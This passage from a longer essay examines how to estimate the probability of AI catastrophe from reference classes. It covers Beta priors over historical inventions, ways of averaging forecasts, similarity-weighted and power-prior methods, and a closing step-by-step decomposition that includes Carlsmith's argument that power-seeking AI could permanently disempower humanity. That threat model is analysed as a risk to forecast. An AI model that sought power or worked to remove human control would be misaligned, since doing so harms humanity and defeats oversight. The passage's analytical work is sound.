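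A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it behaves as if its holder had already seen *a* cases with the outcome and *b* cases without it. Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), which amounts to half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary escape. Its average is 50%. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate becomes

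0.5 / (*n* + 1).

To find *n*, he counted the inventions on a historical timeline for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. His published figure of 0.61% corresponds to 81 inventions, since 0.5/82 is about 0.0061. He also counted categories of invention, treating a weapon and its later replacements as one. That left about nine, and 0.5/10 is 5%. Grouping the inventions therefore makes the estimated risk about eight times as high, using the same history.

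None of the 81 inventions caused human extinction, so the numerator comes entirely from the prior's imaginary half-case. A Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would give 1/83, or about 1.2%. A Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, which starts with a 1% chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, would give 0.01/82, or about 0.012%. These two estimates differ by a factor of 100, though both use the same 81 inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on the prior. He thinks it should perhaps serve as an upper bound, since it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived.

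The record is better at ruling out high rates. If each threatening invention had a 5.5% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all 81 would be about 1%. This is evidence that such inventions are not usually fatal, although only survivors could have compiled the record, as with the record of failed prophecies. With nine categories instead of 81 inventions, the same test rules out only rates above 40%. The record also limits the estimated danger of AI only if AI is about as dangerous as the other inventions on the list, and people who fear AI deny that it is.

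### Two ways of taking an average

Freitas-Groff averaged his 50-year extinction figures in two ways. The arithmetic mean was 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.032%. These averages imply 300 million and about 2.6 million expected deaths, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor worried about a similar gap, between 1% and 0.01%.

Suppose one reference class gives a 50% chance of extinction, another gives 0.01%, and the forecaster trusts them equally. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about 25%. The geometric method instead averages the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1 to 1 for the first class and 1 to 9,999 for the second. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

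If the lower figure dropped from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.1%. This is because the arithmetic mean is mostly the highest figure divided by the number of classes, while the geometric mean is as sensitive to very low figures as to high ones.

Each rule suits a different kind of ignorance. Alex Mennen, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the arithmetic mean for someone who thinks that one of several models is roughly right but has no idea which. Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. If the first and second classes each have a 50% chance of being the right guide, then by the ordinary rules of probability, the probability of extinction is half of 50% plus half of 0.01%.

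The geometric rule makes more sense when each estimate reflects some evidence that the others lack. In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people who begin with the same opinions about a coin that may be biased. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. Each person spreads their credence over the possible biases, with a peak near 70% for the first and near 30% for the second. The arithmetic average of the two spreads keeps both peaks and gives little credence to a fair coin. The geometric average has one peak at 50%, exactly as if a single person had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it correctly favors a fair coin but reflects only half the evidence.

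The right rule depends on what people are averaging as well as on what they know, so the geometric rule is not always better for combining evidence. Suppose the same two people state only their credence that the *next* toss will land heads, one about 70% and the other about 30%. The arithmetic mean of 50% is now the sensible answer. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for a wide range of priors, the arithmetic mean matches the answer that geometric pooling over the biases would give when both people have seen the same number of tosses.

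The arithmetic mean seems easier to defend for rival reference classes, because a forecaster torn between mammoths and asteroids is mostly unsure which is relevant and does not think of them as two samples from one process. But this argument assumes that one of the listed classes is a good guide, and none of them may be if superhuman AI is as new as the critics believe.

The geometric rule has a further difficulty that directly affects estimates of AI catastrophe. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that a geometric average is defined only once someone has decided how to divide the possible outcomes. The example has so far had two outcomes, extinction and survival, but survival can itself be divided in two, according to whether humans keep control.

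| | Extinction | Survival without control | Survival in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Second class | 0.01% | 0.99% | 99% |
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

The figure for extinction in each class is unchanged, but the geometric answer has risen from 1% to 4% because somebody asked a more detailed question. Mennen regards this as a reason to avoid the rule altogether. As with the cube factory, the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, so a method meant to avoid the reference class problem requires another choice of the same kind.

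A reader of Mennen's post replied that the method should be chosen by experience, and that averaging log odds does better in practice. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log odds had a slightly better Brier score (0.116) than the arithmetic mean (0.122). But each of those forecasters had considered the question as a whole. The rate at which humans wiped out mammoths isn't anyone's considered forecast about AI, so the result may not carry over to averaging reference classes.

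Two more examples from the same discussion use the same ten estimates and show that the choice depends on knowledge of the subject, not just the numbers. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, and anyone who bought tickets on that basis would lose money. In the second, nine people reason from the length of a particular genetic sequence and say that the chance of catching a virus containing it is 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every variant of the COVID virus, and says 1 in 10. Here the arithmetic mean is much nearer the truth.

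### What very small numbers do to the result

Geometric averaging is very sensitive to tiny estimates, which are often the least relevant ones. Freitas-Groff's list of known threats includes the chance that the vacuum of space collapses, which one estimate puts at no more than 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ a year. In an equally weighted geometric average of the 16 yearly risks on that list, this entry alone would bring the result below 10⁻⁴¹. This did not happen, apparently because his summary recorded the entry as zero. A single zero would make the average zero, so he replaced zeros with the smallest nonzero figure. This is a sensible repair, but it means that an estimate of zero lowers the average less than an extremely small positive estimate would.

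Freitas-Groff's figure for meat, an example from the class of consumer products, is 2 in 10 billion. He multiplied the share of American meat recalled in a year, about 0.02%, by an assumed one-in-a-million risk of death from recalled meat. Adding this to the two-class example as an equal third class would lower the arithmetic mean from 25% to about 17% and the geometric mean from 1% to about 0.003%. He has good reasons to give products little weight, but the average then depends heavily on the weight chosen.

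The balance between the two classes he trusts most does too. The next table combines only his figures for newly capable species and known threats, using each averaging rule throughout.

| Weight on species | Weight on known threats | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 5.0% | 0.085% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.3% | 0.014% |
| 25% | 75% | 1.7% | 0.002% |

From the top row to the bottom, the arithmetic mean falls to a third of its value and the geometric mean to about a fortieth. The arithmetic mean falls less because known threats contribute almost nothing to it, so it depends almost entirely on the weight given to species. Its stability therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts that animals are a good comparison.

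### Who chooses the list and the weights

In Muehlhauser's restaurant example, the weights come from experience. A diner who has eaten out many times knows whether online reviews or a friend's tips have been the better guide. Muehlhauser also distinguished averaging models from combining them. In a comment on his post, he cited tests in which a standard averaging method did badly because it assumed that exactly one model was correct. A version that also considered blends of models did better. But such methods have to learn which blends work from cases with known outcomes. The hospital that reconciled two models' predictions about its patients also needed such cases. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* presents the hospital's method as a way to make one model consistent with evidence from many classes at once. An average of reference classes for AI is also a prediction method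 in Höltgen's sense, but it has no track record to show whether to trust it.

David Manheim, a superforecaster, discussed which reference classes to include in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). He asked how long Kim Jong Un, then 37, was likely to live. Male life expectancy in North Korea was 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. Manheim expected Hanson and Yudkowsky to choose different classes for the effects of AI, and a dozen AI researchers to suggest at least a dozen more.

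Manheim's explanation is that "models induce reference classes". A demographer thinks of Kim as a man of 37 and a political scientist thinks of him as a dictator, because each has a theory about what kills people like him. Manheim advised consulting several models. When a reader asked how to weight the resulting classes, he replied that weights were better than nothing but not the right answer. In forecasting tournaments, he based his forecasts of share prices on option prices, which already reflect what traders expect, and easily beat rivals who built models from past data. He argued that the choice of class is much less critical once a forecaster has a good model of how prices move.

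That argument is persuasive for shares, where a model can be tested on millions of price movements. For AI it brings back the original difficulty, since the critics deny that anyone has a good model. But it does explain why adding more classes helps less than people might hope. If each class comes from a theory of what matters, then averaging the classes averages the theories, and finding a base rate for a bad theory doesn't improve the theory.

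The same reader noticed that nobody can give a full list of reference classes. Any group of shares over any period could be a reference class for Tesla's price, but a forecaster considers only the few that come to mind. Freitas-Groff's list is limited in the same way. One reader asked him about other human species, such as the Neanderthals, which lived much more like *Homo sapiens* than mammoths did. He had looked into it and thought that perhaps one of about 18 had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, but the evidence was too unclear to put a number on. So he left that class out and gave the animal class more weight. This may have been the best he could do, but his table doesn't show that other human species influenced the result.

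Listing near-duplicate classes also changes the average. If a forecaster lists the 50% class twice, once for species and once for genera, and the 0.01% class once, the arithmetic mean rises from 25% to 33%, and the probability given by the geometric mean of odds rises from 1% to more than 4%. Freitas-Groff reduced the weights of such entries. In his species class, 14 of the 17 rates describe the effects of humans, and nine of those come from the same prehistoric extinctions. That overlap is easy to see, but it is harder to say whether bioweapons and natural pandemics are one class or two, and there is no neutral way to count classes.

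### What the exercise still tells a forecaster

Freitas-Groff anticipated the charge of reference-class tennis, which he called "informative but not all that damning". He concluded that there are many classes to choose from, but argued that some are more plausible than others, that the spread of rates suggests a reasonable range, and that readers can at least see which classes a high or low figure depends on.

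The best argument for his collection is that it shows forecasters what they need to defend, which they don't learn by merely exchanging classes in a game of reference class tennis. The only class in it that gives a probability of extinction in the middle or upper double digits is the megafauna that humans wiped out. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not therefore has to argue that AI will resemble the first humans in America, or else rely on reasons that don't come from base rates. Someone who puts the probability below 1 in 10,000 has to give most of the weight to threats like asteroids, and explain why a machine that can plan is no more dangerous than an asteroid.

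The range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is harder to interpret, because it includes Hubinger's 10% and almost any other figure that people seriously propose, apart from the very confident ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which about 3 percentage points came from AI. This is close to Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean of 3.75% but a hundred times his geometric mean. The forecasts also cover a different period and don't assume that superhuman AI will be built, so their agreement with the arithmetic mean is weak evidence that it is the right average to use. Some of the forecasters may also have had the same examples in mind, such as mammoths and past inventions.

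A forecaster can still use the inside view to adjust the figure afterwards. Muehlhauser's example is the speed of computer processors, which had risen for decades through several changes of technology. Someone who looked only at that record would have expected the rise to continue, but it stalled in about 2004 because of heat and power consumption. A researcher who later checked the industry's forecasts for Muehlhauser found that engineers had identified these obstacles well in advance and got the timing about right. But the researcher found no one who had firmly predicted the stall, and the industry's published targets for the next few years remained far too high. The experts understood the physics and had a clear trend to start from, but they still didn't know how far to adjust their forecasts.

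Freitas-Groff invites the same kind of adjustment, and describes his priors as the start of a conversation. They are a useful start only if the classes are relevant. Averaging can reduce errors that point in different directions, but if the rates drawn from mammoths, meat recalls and asteroids are all uninformative about superhuman AI, their average is uninformative too, however carefully someone weights them. Freitas-Groff weights each class as a whole, using his intuition about its relevance. The weights don't show which features of mammoths or asteroids make them more or less like AI.

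## Weighting past cases by how similar they are

Freitas-Groff weighted whole classes, but a forecaster can instead give each kind of past case a *similarity weight*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much one such case counts as evidence about superhuman AI. At weight 1, a steam engine or a mammoth would count as much as an earlier superhuman AI. At weight 0.1, ten of them together would count that much. The method grew out of Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1930s on when a person may treat different events as repetitions of each other.

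### Exchangeable tosses

Suppose someone is about to toss a coin several times and doesn't know whether it is fair. Their credences are *exchangeable* if, for any number of tosses, the probability they give a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains. For example, they give the same probability to HHT, HTH and THH, which differ only in order.

Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. In Alexander's example, someone suspects that the coin is biased, so seeing a head on the first toss raises their probability of a head on the second.

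De Finetti's representation theorem concerns a person who would treat an endless series of tosses as exchangeable. It proves that this person's credences match those of someone who believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of landing heads, that the tosses are independent once *p* is given, and that some values of *p* are more likely than others. In symbols, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* tosses containing *h* heads is

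P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(p),

where μ is the person's spread of credence over the possible values of *p*, and the integral averages over that spread. If every value is equally likely, HHT has a probability of 1/12, and so do HTH and THH. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments.

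The theorem explains how someone who thinks of probability purely as credence can still learn from frequencies. If μ is a Beta distribution, the person's probability of heads on the next toss is (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), the rule Freitas-Groff applied to inventions. But the person must first judge the tosses exchangeable, and it is inconsistent to use the rule while denying that judgement. In his early work, Carnap held that rationality requires this judgement of anyone who has no evidence about order. De Finetti disagreed, and thought of it as a personal judgement that draws on knowledge of the situation (Huttegger 2016, *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*).

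A forecaster who treats superhuman AI as the 82nd threatening invention is therefore judging that swapping it with any of the other 81 would not change any probabilities. Few people on either side of the argument think AI and dynamite, for example, are interchangeable in this way.

Exchangeability may be the wrong assumption even for coins. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz imagines 20 tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails, ending in a tail. Most people would expect a head next, but they wouldn't if the ten heads and ten tails had come in a jumble. Exchangeability requires the same probability in both cases. Schwarz concludes that a rational person shouldn't start with exchangeable credences, because they should allow for a pattern. He suggests that the credences might obey de Finetti's theorem once the person has set aside a list of simple patterns.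 With inventions, the obvious pattern is a trend. If each invention had come closer to disaster than the last, 81 escapes should reassure us much less than they would if we knew only the count.

### Kinds of case that inform one another

A doctor testing a drug may regard the men in the trial as exchangeable with each other, and the women likewise, but not regard the men as exchangeable with the women. De Finetti called this *partial exchangeability*. A version of his theorem shows that the doctor's credences are those of someone who thinks men have one unknown recovery rate and women have another. If the doctor also thinks the two rates are probably close, good results in men will raise the doctor's probability that the next woman recovers.

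Statisticians often express this closeness with a *hierarchical model*, in which each kind of case has its own unknown rate and the rates come from a common distribution that is also unknown. Results for one age group are evidence about that group's rate, and the rates in all the groups are evidence about the distribution, so the model can estimate the rate for a group with no results. If recovery rates in five adult age groups all lie between 60% and 70%, a doctor might expect about 65% in children and be surprised by 10%. If the five rates were scattered between 5% and 95%, the doctor could still calculate an average but would know very little about children.

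This still depends on judging the groups exchangeable, since the doctor treats children as another group of the same general kind. Someone who thinks the drug works through a hormone that children lack should not use the model.

Once a forecaster treats superhuman AI as a new kind, extra cases of the old kinds add little information about its catastrophe rate. Testing another thousand adults would make the adult rates more precise but wouldn't show how far children differ from adults. Suppose that threatening inventions have a catastrophe rate near zero and that species displaced by a more capable rival die out half the time. A forecaster who treats these two rates and the rate for superhuman AI as draws from the same distribution would expect the AI rate to be very roughly 25%, with enormous uncertainty. The estimate would be about the same if history contained 8,000 harmless inventions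 instead of 81, because there would still be only two kinds to estimate from.

### The similarity-weighted estimate

A full hierarchical model needs assumptions about how rates vary between kinds. Similarity weights are a simpler substitute. The estimate is

(*a* + Σ*w*·*k*) / (*a* + *b* + Σ*w*·*n*),

where *n* is the number of past cases of a given kind, *k* is the number in which the outcome occurred, *w* is the similarity weight for that kind, and Σ means adding up over all the kinds. As before, *a* and *b* describe the prior. If every weight is 0 or 1, each past case is either in the reference class or outside it. Anything between 0 and 1 puts a case partly in.

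Huttegger derives a rule of this form from assumptions about how a person learns. The most important assumption is that the probability of an outcome in one kind of case depends only on how many cases of each kind the person has seen and how often that outcome occurred in each. His weight is positive when seeing an outcome in one kind makes the same outcome more likely in the other. This suggests finding people's weights by asking how much a single case would change their probability. With *a* = *b* = 0.5 and a weight of 1, learning that one displaced species died out raises the probability of AI catastrophe from 50% to 75%, so anyone who finds that jump absurd has rejected a weight of 1. The same case raises the probability to 54.5% at a weight of 0.1 and to 50.5% at 0.01.

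Medical statisticians arrived at the same formula because they want to test new drugs on as few children as possible, so they use results from adults but discount them. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the *power prior* for this purpose in 2000. If *k* of *n* adults recovered, the probability of that result, for a recovery rate *p*, is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The statistician raises this expression to the power *w* before updating on it, which has the same effect as seeing *wk* recoveries among *wn* adults. A power of 0 leaves the initial prior unchanged, and a power of 1 is an ordinary update on the adult data (*From priors to performance*, 2026). Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, shows that a prior of one half for each outcome gives exactly the estimate above with *a* = *b* = 0.5.

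### An invented example

Suppose the record contains 81 threatening inventions, none of which caused a catastrophe, and 10 displaced species, 5 of which died out. The count of inventions matches the one behind Freitas-Groff's estimate, and the other figures are invented. For simplicity, both kinds of case get the same weight. The estimate is the average of a distribution of credence over possible rates, and the fourth column gives the range containing the middle 90% of that distribution. The last column repeats the calculation for someone who starts by assigning catastrophe a 1% chance (*a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.99).

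| Weight | What the 91 cases count as | Estimate, *a* = *b* = 0.5 | Middle 90% of that distribution | Estimate from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 cases | 6% | 2.5% to 10.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 cases | 10% | 0.6% to 28% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.91 of a case | 29% | 0.3% to 82% | 3.1% |
| 0 | nothing | 50% | 0.6% to 99.4% | 1% |

As the past cases become less similar, the distribution spreads out until it covers almost everything from 0 to 1, but the forecaster still has a probability. Someone who accepts the critics' second premise, that no past case shares the features that matter, should therefore hold a very uncertain probability rather than none.

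The uncertainty affects how quickly a forecaster should change their mind. Suppose somebody builds a superhuman AI that does no harm, and it counts as one case at full weight. The forecaster who began at 6% moves to 5.9%, while the one who began at 29% moves to 19%.

But when past cases get very little weight, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, as the last column shows. At a weight of 1, forecasters with very different priors end up at 6% and 5.4%, and could reasonably say that the record had settled their disagreement. At a weight of 0.01, they end up at 29% and 3.1%, because the prior now makes up about half of each estimate, compared with about 1% when the past cases count in full. Critics who used to object that any figure for AI catastrophe reflects the choice of reference class can now make the same objection about the prior, and for a case as unusual as superhuman AI, they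 are largely right.

The estimate in the third column rises as the cases become less similar only because the prior of 50% is higher than the record of 5 catastrophes in 91 cases. For someone who starts at 1%, the estimate falls, so the rise is not evidence that novelty is dangerous.

### Who sets the weights

Inventions and species can have different weights. With a weight of 0.1 for inventions and 0.01 for species, the estimate is 6%. Swapping the two weights gives 36%. Someone who gives full weight to inventions and none to species gets 0.6%, and someone who does the reverse gets 50%. So two people can still play reference-class tennis by choosing different weights, but they have to state how much of the other side's record they are discarding, and a weight of exactly zero is hard to defend.

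Reznik has worked out which weight would give the best predictions. It depends on how many past cases there are and on how far their rate differs from the rate in the new kind. If past cases have the outcome 5% of the time and the new kind would have it 10% of the time, the best weight for 91 past cases is about 0.25. If the new kind would have it 30% of the time, the best weight is about 0.03. (Reznik's formula is for long runs of new cases, so these figures are rough.)

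Old cases also have a maximum total weight, however many there are. In the example with rates of 5% and 10%, even a million of them count as no more than about 30 cases of the new kind, and with rates of 5% and 30%, no more than two or three. The weight of each old case therefore has to shrink as the list grows. If the forecaster instead fixed it at 0.01, a list of 8,100 harmless inventions would count as 81 full cases and push the estimate below 1%, even though the forecaster had judged inventions to be a very poor guide.

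To use Reznik's formula, a forecaster must already know how far the rate for superhuman AI differs from the rates for inventions and species, and anyone who knew that would not need the formula. Still, on Reznik's measure, a weight ten times too high loses almost five times as much accuracy as a weight ten times too low. This favours discounting the historical record heavily, whether the record is reassuring or alarming. But heavy discounting also makes the estimate depend more on the prior.

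Drug researchers usually base the weight on how well the old data agree with the new data. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, reviewed 218 methods of this general sort, of which 184 were Bayesian. Of the Bayesian methods, 164 adapt the weight in this way and 20 fix it in advance. In a trial on children, for example, an adaptive method gives earlier results from adults more weight if the first children respond much as the adults did, and less if they respond differently.

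Some methods give each earlier study its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version that links these weights in a hierarchical model, so that a statistician who finds one earlier study reliable will trust the others somewhat more.

Adaptive weights have known faults even in medicine. Reznik cites a proof that, with enough data, the learned weight on each old case falls to zero if the old and new rates differ at all, but doesn't reach 1 if they are identical. He thinks the fall to zero is correct, since a vast number of old cases at a tiny weight can still count for as much as a few new ones. But when the rates are identical, a weight below 1 loses useful information from the old cases.

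The difficulty is more basic for AI because there are no results from superhuman AI, and Wang and colleagues left out any method that had no main results from the new population. An adaptive method would have no new data to adapt to. A forecaster who is unsure about the weight can spread their credence over several weights, but the spread never changes without new cases. Giving equal credence to the four weights in the table produces an estimate of about 24%, the average of 6%, 10%, 29% and 50%.

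Wang and colleagues note that international guidelines for drug regulators require both agreement in the data and reasons to think the two populations are alike in whatever affects the course of the disease and the response to treatment. A company that wants to use adult results for children therefore has to argue from biology. A similar argument from past extinctions to AI would have to explain why species died out when a rival arrived, and establish whether those causes would be present again.

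### Learning the weights from the past

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) tries to remove personal judgement from the weights without needing any new cases. In its example, Mary asks her doctor how likely an operation is to succeed. The doctor has records of earlier patients, who differ from Mary in age, body weight and blood pressure. Gilboa and colleagues keep all the patients instead of choosing which to include. They add up the similarity weights of the patients whose operations succeeded and divide by the total weight of all the patients.

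*Empirical Similarity* (2006) had already axiomatised a rule for weighting past cases by similarity, and pointed out that two familiar methods are special cases of it. The rule gives the frequency in the whole record if every past case has the same weight, and the frequency in the narrowest class if only identical cases have any weight.

A statistician chooses the weights that would have worked best in the past. This means deciding how much age, body weight and blood pressure each matter, predicting every old case from all the others, and adjusting the importance of each feature until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Mary needs a statistician to choose the general form of the calculation, but she doesn't need a doctor's opinion about which patients resemble her.

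We can try this on the invented record, with "invention or species" as the only feature. Suppose each case has a weight of 1 for predicting cases of its own kind and some smaller weight for predicting cases of the other kind. The smaller weight that gives the best predictions is about 0.015, with a total squared error of 3.05, compared with 4.83 if all cases count equally. Inventions and species in this record are therefore almost useless for predicting each other. This result comes from the data rather than intuition, but it gives no information about how much either of them resembles superhuman AI.

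The same problem arises with any feature that never varied in the past. For example, no invention or rival species on the list could improve its own design at will. A statistician can give that feature any weight without changing the predictions for past cases, so the errors in those predictions can't show whether it matters. Most of the features that worry people about superhuman AI are of this kind.

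The formula of Gilboa and colleagues also has no prior, so multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the answer, because the number cancels. In the invented example, the answer is 5 in 91, or about 5.5%, whether the past cases are all very similar to AI or all very remote from it, as long as the ratios between their weights stay the same. The formula would need a prior for a record of remote cases to count for less than a record of close ones.

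Gilboa and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't follow a trend. In their example, an outcome occurs 10% of the time when some quantity is 1, 20% when it is 2, 30% when it is 3 and 40% when it is 4. Most people would guess 50% when the quantity is 5, but a weighted average of the past rates can't exceed 40%. If the danger from machines rises with their ability, an average over cases involving less able machines will understate the danger from more able ones for the same reason.

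Gilboa and colleagues also justify the formula with an axiom about merging records. If Mary consults two doctors with separate sets of patients and both expect success, she should still expect success when they combine their records. A person who keeps revising the weights as data arrive will break this axiom. Gilboa and colleagues suggest revising the weights only at intervals, and admit this solution is awkward.

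Their last example is George, an investor who wants to know the probability of another war in the Middle East within a year. Each war changes the chances of the next, because governments learn from it and alter their plans, whereas one patient's operation rarely affects another's. Gilboa and colleagues know of no method that would give George an objective probability, though he still has to decide whether to invest. An AI catastrophe seems closer to George's war than to Mary's operation. People who had lived through the invention of nuclear weapons built institutions to control them, and fear of an AI catastrophe is already changing what companies and governments do. So Gilboa and colleagues would probably not claim that their method gives an objective probability of AI catastrophe.

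### Goodman's arbitrary predicates

Every similarity weight depends on a list of features, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how much can depend on which descriptions are included. He defined an object as *grue* if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Counting past cases therefore supports "the next emerald will be green" and "the next emerald will be grue" equally well, but an emerald first examined after the date would have to be blue to be grue.

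A similar made-up word for technology is *glethal*, which describes an invention that arrives before 2030 and spares humanity, or arrives later and ends it. All 81 inventions on the list are glethal. With weights of 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.5, the chance that the next threatening invention is also glethal is 81.5/82, or 99.4%. If that invention arrives after 2030, this means a 99.4% chance of extinction, whereas classifying the same 81 inventions by whether they ended humanity gives 0.6%.

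Nobody should take the 99.4% seriously. People reject "glethal" because they don't believe a machine's arrival date affects what it does. The record alone can't justify rejecting it, because the record fits both descriptions perfectly. Thorn notes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that theories since Reichenbach have mostly postponed this problem. They require descriptions to be "projectable", meaning suitable for extending from known cases to new ones, but don't explain which descriptions are. Thorn proposes criteria for when a statistic is relevant, which would rule out artificial classes such as the one he built around Flint the dachshund.

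The disputed descriptions of AI are harder to rule out than "glethal". For example, "able to outthink its makers" separates superhuman AI from every invention so far, just as a date would. A sceptic can call this an arbitrary line drawn around the one case somebody fears. Someone who fears a catastrophe will answer that the ability to outthink people, unlike a date, could plausibly cause one. This answer seems better than the sceptic's, but it depends on a theory of what makes machines dangerous, and similarity weights were supposed to reduce the need for such a theory. Yudkowsky's test for telling a reference class from an analogy has the same weakness.

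### Inferring something about the overlap

Similarity weights treat inventions and displaced species as separate sources of evidence. But superhuman AI might belong to both classes at once, as an invention that is also a more capable rival. Thorn's method for John Smith applies to overlaps of this kind. If the outcome has a rate of *r* in one class and *s* in the other, his estimate for something in both classes is

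*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)).

Thorn's estimate is about 61% for rates of 40% and 70%. For rates of 60% and 70%, it is about 78%, which is higher than either. Kyburg and Teng's rule excludes this result because it keeps the answer between the two rates. Thorn, however, finds it plausible that two separate reasons to expect something are together stronger than one. If either rate is 50%, his estimate equals the other rate.

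*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* retells a puzzle that can be used to test Thorn's formula. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout there. Thorn's formula combines the rates of 90% and 67% into a 95% probability that he paid. The totals show that he must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so at least one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. The formula correctly makes it likely that Alfred paid, and Thorn accepts that better information about the overlap should override it whenever such information is available.

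A referee objected that nothing obvious prevents someone from replacing the method's pairs with groups of three, one from the first class and two from the second. With rates of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50% and these triples give 25%. The triples in effect count the second class twice, much as Freitas-Groff's average did with near-duplicates. Thorn replies that a narrower set of triples, in which the last two members are the same individual, brings the answer back to 50%. To stop this exchange from continuing forever, he has to limit the size of the groups, and he admits that he has no direct and compelling argument for a limit.

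Applied to the made-up record, the method gives a strangely low estimate. The rate is 0.6% for inventions, after allowing for the prior, and 50% for displaced species. Because the formula treats 50% as neutral, the estimate for an invention that is also a rival is still 0.6%. The species cases have no effect on it, even though a 50% chance of extinction is alarming if extinction is otherwise rare.

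John Pollock's version of the method allows for this by including a background rate, which is how common the outcome is in general. If the background rate of catastrophe is 6%, Pollock's formula gives 9% for the overlap. If it is 1%, the formula gives 38%. Thorn finds such results peculiar and points out that with a background rate of 1%, two classes with rates of 50% would imply 99% for their overlap. That result is reasonable if the classes provide independent evidence, since each multiplies the odds by 99, but it would be badly wrong if they largely repeat the same evidence.

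For inventions and displaced species, nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how the two features interact. The background rate is also as contestable as any reference class. Mammoths could not influence what kind of hunter arrived, whereas people will design and train any machine that might displace them. How much safer that makes the machine than other rivals, if at all, depends on how well the training works.

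## Splitting the catastrophe into steps that have base rates

Companies already train AI systems and record what those systems do, so people can partly measure how well training works. This suggests another answer to the critics' second premise, that no past case shares the relevant features of superhuman AI. Some of the steps leading to a catastrophe could be familiar even if the catastrophe as a whole would be new. A forecaster who uses *decomposition* estimates the probability of the catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it.

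The method depends on the chain rule. For three steps, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the bar means "given". The rule holds for any events, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

Nuclear engineers apply this step-by-step approach to accidents that no reactor has had. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes their two main tools. An *event tree* starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

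Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling fails after 1 in 100 bursts, and the outer building then fails to hold in the radiation 1 time in 10. The chance of a large release is then one in a million per year. Engineers can estimate this without a record of large releases, because they can count burst pipes and test pumps and buildings separately.

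### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known decomposition of AI risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He worries that such a system would have a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, since these help with almost any goal.

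Carlsmith gave a credence to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true.

| Step | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty: systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
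| Damage: some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Permanent loss of human control already counts as AI catastrophe, so the relevant figure is the 5.4% in the fifth row. The last step is a moral judgement about how bad a future run by such machines would be, and Carlsmith says he hadn't thought about it very much.

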